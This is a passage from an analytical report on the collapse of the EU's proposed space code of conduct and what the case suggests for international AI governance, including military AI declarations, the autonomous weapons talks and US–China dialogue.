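Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk, accuses Russia and China of stalling, and says the critics' arguments "didn't need to be persuasive, since their purpose was delay". He points out that the two countries said they feared an arms race in space, yet wanted the code to leave out military activities. Brazil and others proposed sending the code to the UN's space committee, which does not deal with military matters.

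Krepon is not neutral, since his own institute wrote the first version of the code. Rose's remark also points to a more straightforward motive for Russia and China, which was to keep a voluntary text from displacing their treaty. But the demand for consensus without a deadline supports Krepon's charge, because it would have let any government stall the talks indefinitely. Krepon also concedes that the critics were "exactly right" that the drafting had not been inclusive enough. The two explanations are compatible, since the EU's handling of the process gave Russia and China allies they might not otherwise have had.

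Beard, a former Pentagon lawyer, thinks the code was a bad idea regardless of how the EU handled it. He argues that if several leading space powers stayed out, it could not address the main security problems and might increase tension. He also argues that diplomats were adding a vague text on top of more effective technical guidelines, and that democracies might feel bound by promises that other governments ignored. These are reasons to doubt that the code would have worked, but they do not explain why it collapsed in New York, where delegates agreed that it should be voluntary.

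Meyer puts more weight on the process. He proposed that a group of states from several regions ask the General Assembly for an open-ended working group on the code. He wrote that this would remove the grounds for opposition from the BRICS and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries. The Assembly later set up a similar group on responsible behaviour in space, which makes it possible to test his argument.

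### Similar efforts inside and outside the UN

| Process | Under the UN? | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague missile code, 2002 | No | Notice of missile and space launches | About 130 states by 2010, without China |
| UN expert group, 2012–13 | Yes, 15 experts | Voluntary measures, civil and military | Consensus report |
| European code, 2007–15 | No | Conduct in space, civil and military | Never opened for signature |
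| Sustainability guidelines, 2010–19 | Yes, the UN space committee | Safety and debris in civil activities | 21 guidelines by consensus |
| UN working group, 2022–23 | Yes, all member states | Responsible behaviour, mainly military | No report |

The expert group is the best evidence that procedure mattered. Its members came from 15 countries, including Brazil, China, Russia, South Africa and the United States. Its report, finished in July 2013, two months after the bad start in Kiev, recommended many of the same measures as the code, such as notice of planned manoeuvres and dangerous re-entries, and exchanges of information on space policy. Victor Vasiliev, the Russian diplomat who chaired the group, told the General Assembly in October 2015 that the code had "the same roots" and needed "an appropriate procedure and platform", according to the United Nations' *Joint ad hoc meeting of the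 First and Fourth Committees*.

But the experts were agreeing on options that no government had to adopt. Meyer could identify perhaps one recommendation that UN members had carried out, which was to hold that joint meeting.

The sustainability guidelines are weaker evidence. They show that the UN can produce voluntary rules for space by consensus, but the work took nine years and left out the military questions that divided governments over the code. Agreement has since become harder even on sustainability. In June 2026 the committee's working group could not agree on all of its next work plan, the Secure World Foundation reports.

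The Hague code shows that a code can survive without a UN mandate. It grew out of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restrict exports of missile technology, which many outsiders regarded as a Western club. Marta reports that several experts call this origin the code's "original sin". Its sponsors opened it without the objectors, and Russia and the United States both joined, although in 2010 Brazil, China, Iran, Mexico and North Korea were outside it and members were notifying few of their launches. The EU could also have opened its space code without the objectors in 2015. Krepon urged supporters to start applying it while talks continued at the UN, but the EU wanted as many countries as possible to join and chose not to go ahead with fewer.

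The working group of 2022–23 had the General Assembly mandate that the code lacked, and any member state could take part. According to West (2024), in *The Open-Ended Working Group on Reducing Space Threats*, the chair gave up after three days of closed talks on a final report and proposed a procedural one that only described the meetings. Russia and China opposed even that, with support from Cuba, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela.

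Many of their arguments had already come up in the dispute over the code. China called the distinction between responsible and irresponsible behaviour a political tool and wanted the UN space committee to handle debris from anti-satellite tests. Venezuela said voluntary norms could not replace law. The United States had offered to let the report mention Russia's "no first placement" pledge, but this did not secure agreement.

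Several other critics of the European code had softened their positions, however. The Philippines, which had objected to the code's references to security, now gave the chair's draft its strongest endorsement, speaking for 33 states. Sri Lanka accepted the draft as a basis for agreement, and Brazil and Chile backed the procedural report. This suggests that drafting outside the UN reduced support for the EU's code among developing countries, but that a UN mandate alone would not have won over Russia and China.

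The comparison is imperfect because circumstances had changed by the time the group first met. Russia's destructive test in 2021 had made debris a more urgent problem, and its full-scale invasion of Ukraine had just begun. Bataille (2025), in *The EU as a Key Player in Multilateral Forums on Space Security*, blames both rising tension and older disagreements for the difficulty of reaching consensus. A UN process that began in 2008 might have done better. But agreement is still possible when tension is high. A UN expert group on preventing an arms race in space reached consensus in 2024, according to the Secure World Foundation.

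### A narrower pledge and a new working group

The American pledge of April 2022 against destructive anti-satellite tests avoided the quarrel over authorship. Each government made its own declaration, so there was no common text for others to resent. The General Assembly endorsed the idea by majority vote in resolution 77/41, so Russia and China could not block it. By 2023, 37 states had made the pledge, including all EU members. In *Charting Europe's Space Future*, Di Pippo (2025), who observed the 2015 meeting as head of the UN's space office, sees a link between this resolution and the failed code.

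Curtis Schmeichel, a Canadian official, argued in July 2026 that the pledge had helped prevent any further test since 2021. It may have, but Russia and China had held no such test either, despite not accepting the norm, so they must have had other reasons. The pledge is also much narrower than the code, because it does not cover weapons based in orbit or require notice of a close approach.

The UN has since tried to bring the rival approaches together. The General Assembly had approved two separate working groups but then replaced them with one for 2025–28, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Open-ended working group on the prevention of an arms race*. The group's first session, in April 2025, became "mired in the deep ruts" of older disputes, according to Project Ploughshares' *Open in Name Only*, and West saw only "cautious progress" in the second.

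The third session, on 6–10 July 2026, brought more specific proposals. VCDNP's *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats* (2026) summarises an event during the session where Schmeichel presented a Canadian paper on turning the test pledge into a treaty. He compared the proposal to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, which governments accepted after failing to agree on a complete ban. Pakistan offered draft wording for both binding obligations and voluntary norms. In its *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), the Secure World Foundation suggested voluntary notice of launches, manoeuvres and close approaches, much as the European code had.

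The EU now accepts that voluntary norms and binding agreements can go together, and it told the Conference on Disarmament so in August, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns of rising threats in space* (2026). The working group's recommendations are due in mid-2028. If it works by consensus, as the last one did, a single government could block them.

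## What does the case warn of in AI governance, and where does the comparison fail?

No published work appears to apply the lessons of the European code's failure to AI at any length, so the comparison is a hypothesis that still needs testing against current AI agreements.

Writers who look to space for lessons about AI usually choose the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which succeeded. Harding's *Lessons from history* (2020) points out that governments signed it in the middle of the Cold War and still declared space exploration "the province of all mankind". Quartz's *How to regulate AI according to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty* contrasts the treaty with the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the G20 adopted in 2019. The United States had blocked a French and Canadian plan for a regulatory body the year before. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament,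 told Quartz that such principles "don't really have teeth". According to Simon Chesterman's review essay *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), Harding argues in a later book that AI gives the United States another chance to lead.

The 1967 treaty shows that rivals can agree in a tense period. But Washington and Moscow agreed partly by leaving out conventional weapons, and nearly sixty years of diplomacy have not closed that gap. Anyone who takes the treaty as a model for AI should also look at the failed attempts to close it.

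Other authors discuss AI and space together without drawing on the code. Péczeli (2024) groups AI with space weapons and other emerging technologies, and argues that arms control can manage competition in them but not limit their development. Meyer (2016), in *Outer Space and Cyberspace*, writes that cooperation often moves from norms to political arrangements and then to binding agreements. The European code would have been a middle step in that sequence.

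### Two warnings

If one group of states writes a voluntary code and then offers it to others, those governments may refuse it because of who wrote it, even when they accept much of its content. Brazil and India made this complaint about the European code. If one camp promotes a voluntary text while another promotes a binding one, each text can give its backers a reason to reject the other, as happened with the code and the PPWT.

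Both warnings concern governments' motives, which a list of signatories does not show. A government that does not sign may object to the text or to who wrote it, or it may want no limits at all.

| AI text | Who launched it | UN mandate | What it offers others | Main absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration on military AI, 2023 | United States | None | Shared principles and talks among endorsers | China, Russia |
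| Military AI summit declaration, 2026 | Spain, hosting a series begun by the Netherlands and South Korea | None | Shared principles | United States, China |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023, and proposed cooperation organisation, 2025 | China | None, though China wants a leading role for the UN | Access to technology and training | The initiative has no signing process |
| Paris Call, 2026 | France | None | Alerts about serious incidents | United States, China |
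| Two General Assembly resolutions, 2024 | United States and China, one each | The Assembly adopted both | Support for access and training | None |

### The military declarations

The American declaration most resembles the European code. The State Department published its own text in February 2023, then consulted other governments on a revised version, which it launched in November. More than 50 states endorsed it, but Russia and China did not. *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024), by Tim Sweijs and Sofia Romansky for the Canadian research institute CIGI, reports the main criticism, that the declaration never defines "responsible AI".

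The United States first presented the declaration in The Hague, at a summit on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea had organised. China endorsed the summit's call to action but not the American text. Neither text was binding, and critics faulted the call for lacking the same definition. China's choice therefore fits the warning about authorship, but the American text was also more detailed, and China may have objected to the details.

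The later summits fit the comparison less well. The organisers consulted governments in several regions before the second meeting, in Seoul in 2024. More than 60 states endorsed the resulting "Blueprint for Action", but China did not (Romansky, 2025, *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*). At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries supported the declaration. The United States, which had endorsed both earlier texts, joined China in refusing. Support fell after the organisers had widened the consultation, so complaints about drafting can't explain the decline.

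In *World powers failed to agree on military AI control*, Orlonskaya, citing press reports, blames the failure on tension between the United States and its European partners, which made some states avoid even political commitments. Romansky describes a more lasting problem. Some governments do not want to restrict themselves while their rivals remain free, and they may prefer a weak agreement that preserves whatever advantage they think they have. Such governments would hesitate over even a fully inclusive text.

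The United States did produce a declaration, because it went ahead without the objectors, much as the sponsors of the Hague missile code did. But without China or Russia, the declaration does nothing to limit the militaries that most worry its signatories.

### China's proposals and the Paris Call

China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop AI and opposes exclusive groups. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters.

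China wrote the initiative alone, just as the EU wrote its code, so Western governments could raise the same objection to its origin. But China made development a central part of its offer from the start, while the EU addressed access to space only after other countries complained.

Offering technology still leaves open who controls an organisation. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Many discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. In one of the reviewed studies, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to cement American dominance. They argue that AI proposals that lock in one country's lead will not look fair to its rivals.

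Governments may care less about who wrote a proposed agreement than about whether it would preserve the author's advantage. If so, consulting them earlier helps only when they can change the terms.

France's Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is a smaller venture. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The call is less than a month old, so those absences are weak evidence about whether its French origin is a problem. Google and Meta's absence also shows that companies can have their own reasons to stay out.

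The warning about rival texts is harder to apply to these proposals. The American declaration is voluntary, and China's initiative is a political statement rather than a draft treaty, so neither government can reject the other's text by pointing to its own binding alternative. Washington and Beijing are competing over who leads and where governments meet, which could still divide states into camps.

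### The dispute over autonomous weapons

States disagree about binding rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. They have discussed these weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. An expert group under the convention produced 11 guiding principles in 2019. By 2023, SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, described "a strong sense of déjà vu" as delegates again argued over whether rules should be binding or voluntary and whether a definition had to come first. Delegates to the space talks had argued over both questions too.

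The group made some progress that year. SIPRI's *International governance of artificial intelligence, cyberspace and outer space* reports that the group adopted language that could support two-tier regulation, which usually means banning some autonomous weapons and restricting others.

Large majorities in the General Assembly wanted more:

- In 2023 its First Committee backed a resolution by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia and India voted against and China abstained, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*.
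- In November 2025 the committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution asking the convention's members to finish the elements of an agreement with a view to negotiations, as Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) recorded. The full Assembly adopted it in December by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).
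- In autumn 2026, 163 states voted in favour, by the count in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

The expert group seemed to settle the question of definition in September 2026, when 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross had already welcomed a set of elements in the draft that reflected "areas of convergence" among the parties, in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). But campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

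Two months later the convention's members met in Geneva to decide what to do next. A dispute over observers' rights delayed the start, and Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) attributed the delay to Russia. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. On 21 November the members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names Israel, Russia and the United States as opponents.

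These talks had an official forum, a mandate and long consultation, all of which the European code lacked, and they still produced no firm commitment. This is further evidence that procedure alone did not cause the code's collapse. The talks also suggest that arguments about definitions can hide a deeper reluctance to accept limits. The United States has long complained that the PPWT defines space weapons badly, but agreement on what an autonomous weapon is did not persuade the United States or Russia to negotiate binding limits.

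The sides differ from those in the space dispute, however. Russia and the United States both resist binding rules on autonomous weapons, while countries such as Austria, Brazil and Mexico lead the campaign for them. The main division is between the leading military powers and states with less to give up, so rivalry between two texts is not blocking agreement.

A 2025 vote on AI in the command of nuclear weapons shows a similar division. The First Committee approved a resolution on the risks by 118 votes to 9. According to the United Nations, France, Israel, North Korea and Russia were among those voting against. These four states have little in common diplomatically, but all have nuclear weapons, though Israel does not acknowledge its own.

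### Agreements between rivals

Some recent agreements count against both warnings. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese-led one on helping countries build AI skills and infrastructure. Each text had one main author, but both passed without a vote, and neither government blocked the other's text. In August 2025 the Assembly agreed, again without a vote, to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on governing it.

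The sponsors had an easier task than the EU, because both 2024 resolutions left out military uses, as the UN's space sustainability guidelines had, and no government had to give anything up. Still, the resolutions show that governments will accept a rival's draft when it comes through a body where they all have a seat and they see little to lose by agreeing.

Direct talks between the United States and China are more relevant to military AI. Romansky notes that in 2024 the two governments agreed to emphasise human control over nuclear command. In September 2026, after a summit, the US announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always take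 part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement from the talks contained this promise. An oral promise is weaker than even a voluntary code because other governments can't check its wording. But the talks include the two countries that refused the summit declaration in A Coruña, and neither had to accept a third party's text.

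Private experts have tried to overcome the problem of authorship by drafting together from the start. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems* resulted from two years of discreet meetings among Chinese, American and other specialists, including former officials. The organisers wanted participants to "break away from public positions" before military AI became too common to limit.

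That reverses the EU's order, since the rivals' experts helped write the text before anyone presented it to governments. But in the space case, Russian experts' work on the Stimson Center's early code did not stop Russia from opposing the European one. Experts can find wording that both sides might accept, but their governments still have to want an agreement.

### What is different about AI

The comparison still has some value despite these differences. Hatz finds that historical analogies can supply cautions even when two technologies are very different, and that a policy's poor fit with AI can itself be a useful lesson. Two cautions she relays about method also apply to the European code: history offers no direct test of what would otherwise have happened, and a single case is thin evidence.

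One difference is that private companies lead AI development. The European code relied on governments to control companies, whereas AI companies can make commitments themselves, as some did in Paris, without waiting for the US or Chinese government. Their role also complicates diplomacy because, as Romansky points out, governments find it harder to judge one another's progress when companies lead the work, and many products serve both civilian and military buyers.

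Software is also harder to observe than satellites. Training an AI system for military use or changing its purpose leaves no trace like a debris cloud. CIGI suggests checking compliance by examining a system's technical features or monitoring how armed forces use it, but secrecy obstructs both methods. AI in this way resembles the PPWT's hardest cases, such as the debris-removal craft with a robotic arm.

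Several proposals in Hatz's review concentrate on computer chips, which are physical and come from few suppliers. Baker, whose work she discusses, thinks this could make verification manageable. Sastry and colleagues see limits to comparing chips with uranium, because chips are not radioactive and are harder to detect. Once somebody releases a trained model, others may also be able to run it without the hardware used to train it. Scharre and Lamberth, in Hatz's account, favour limits on specific, well-defined military uses of AI, where states want the limits and can verify compliance. The American pledge against destructive anti-satellite tests met a similar standard, but few military uses of AI are as visible as a satellite breaking up.

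AI also changes faster. More than six years passed between ministers' approval of the EU's code and the meeting that ended it. An AI text that took as long could describe systems no longer in use, and it would be hard to update if, like the code, it required every subscriber to consent to amendments. Romansky adds that the core problems of military AI may stay the same while the technology changes. That is a reason to prefer rules about responsibility and human control to rules tied to particular models.

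The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the clearest exception to the warning about authorship. It is voluntary, but it accompanies the AI Act, a binding law whose rules for such models began to apply in August 2025, as Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains. A company that rejects the code must still obey the law to offer its models in Europe. The EU never had comparable leverage over Russian or Chinese satellites. It also has little leverage over foreign armies, because the Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

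Romansky nevertheless wants diplomats working on military AI to borrow ideas from the Act, including its focus on specific risks and its investment in oversight. Those ideas may be useful, but the space case suggests that the EU should bring them to talks where countries draft the text together, instead of presenting another finished text.

Many overlapping institutions already deal with AI, and CIGI maps 13 sets of norms relevant to its military use. Several works in Hatz's review predict that this patchwork will continue and advise against copying any single institution. The Bennett School (2026), at the University of Cambridge, likewise argues for "pragmatic pluralism", with cooperation developing by sector and region. A patchwork would make the failure of any one text less damaging than the European code's collapse was for space. But it would also give governments more chances to argue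 about where to negotiate, as they did over the code.
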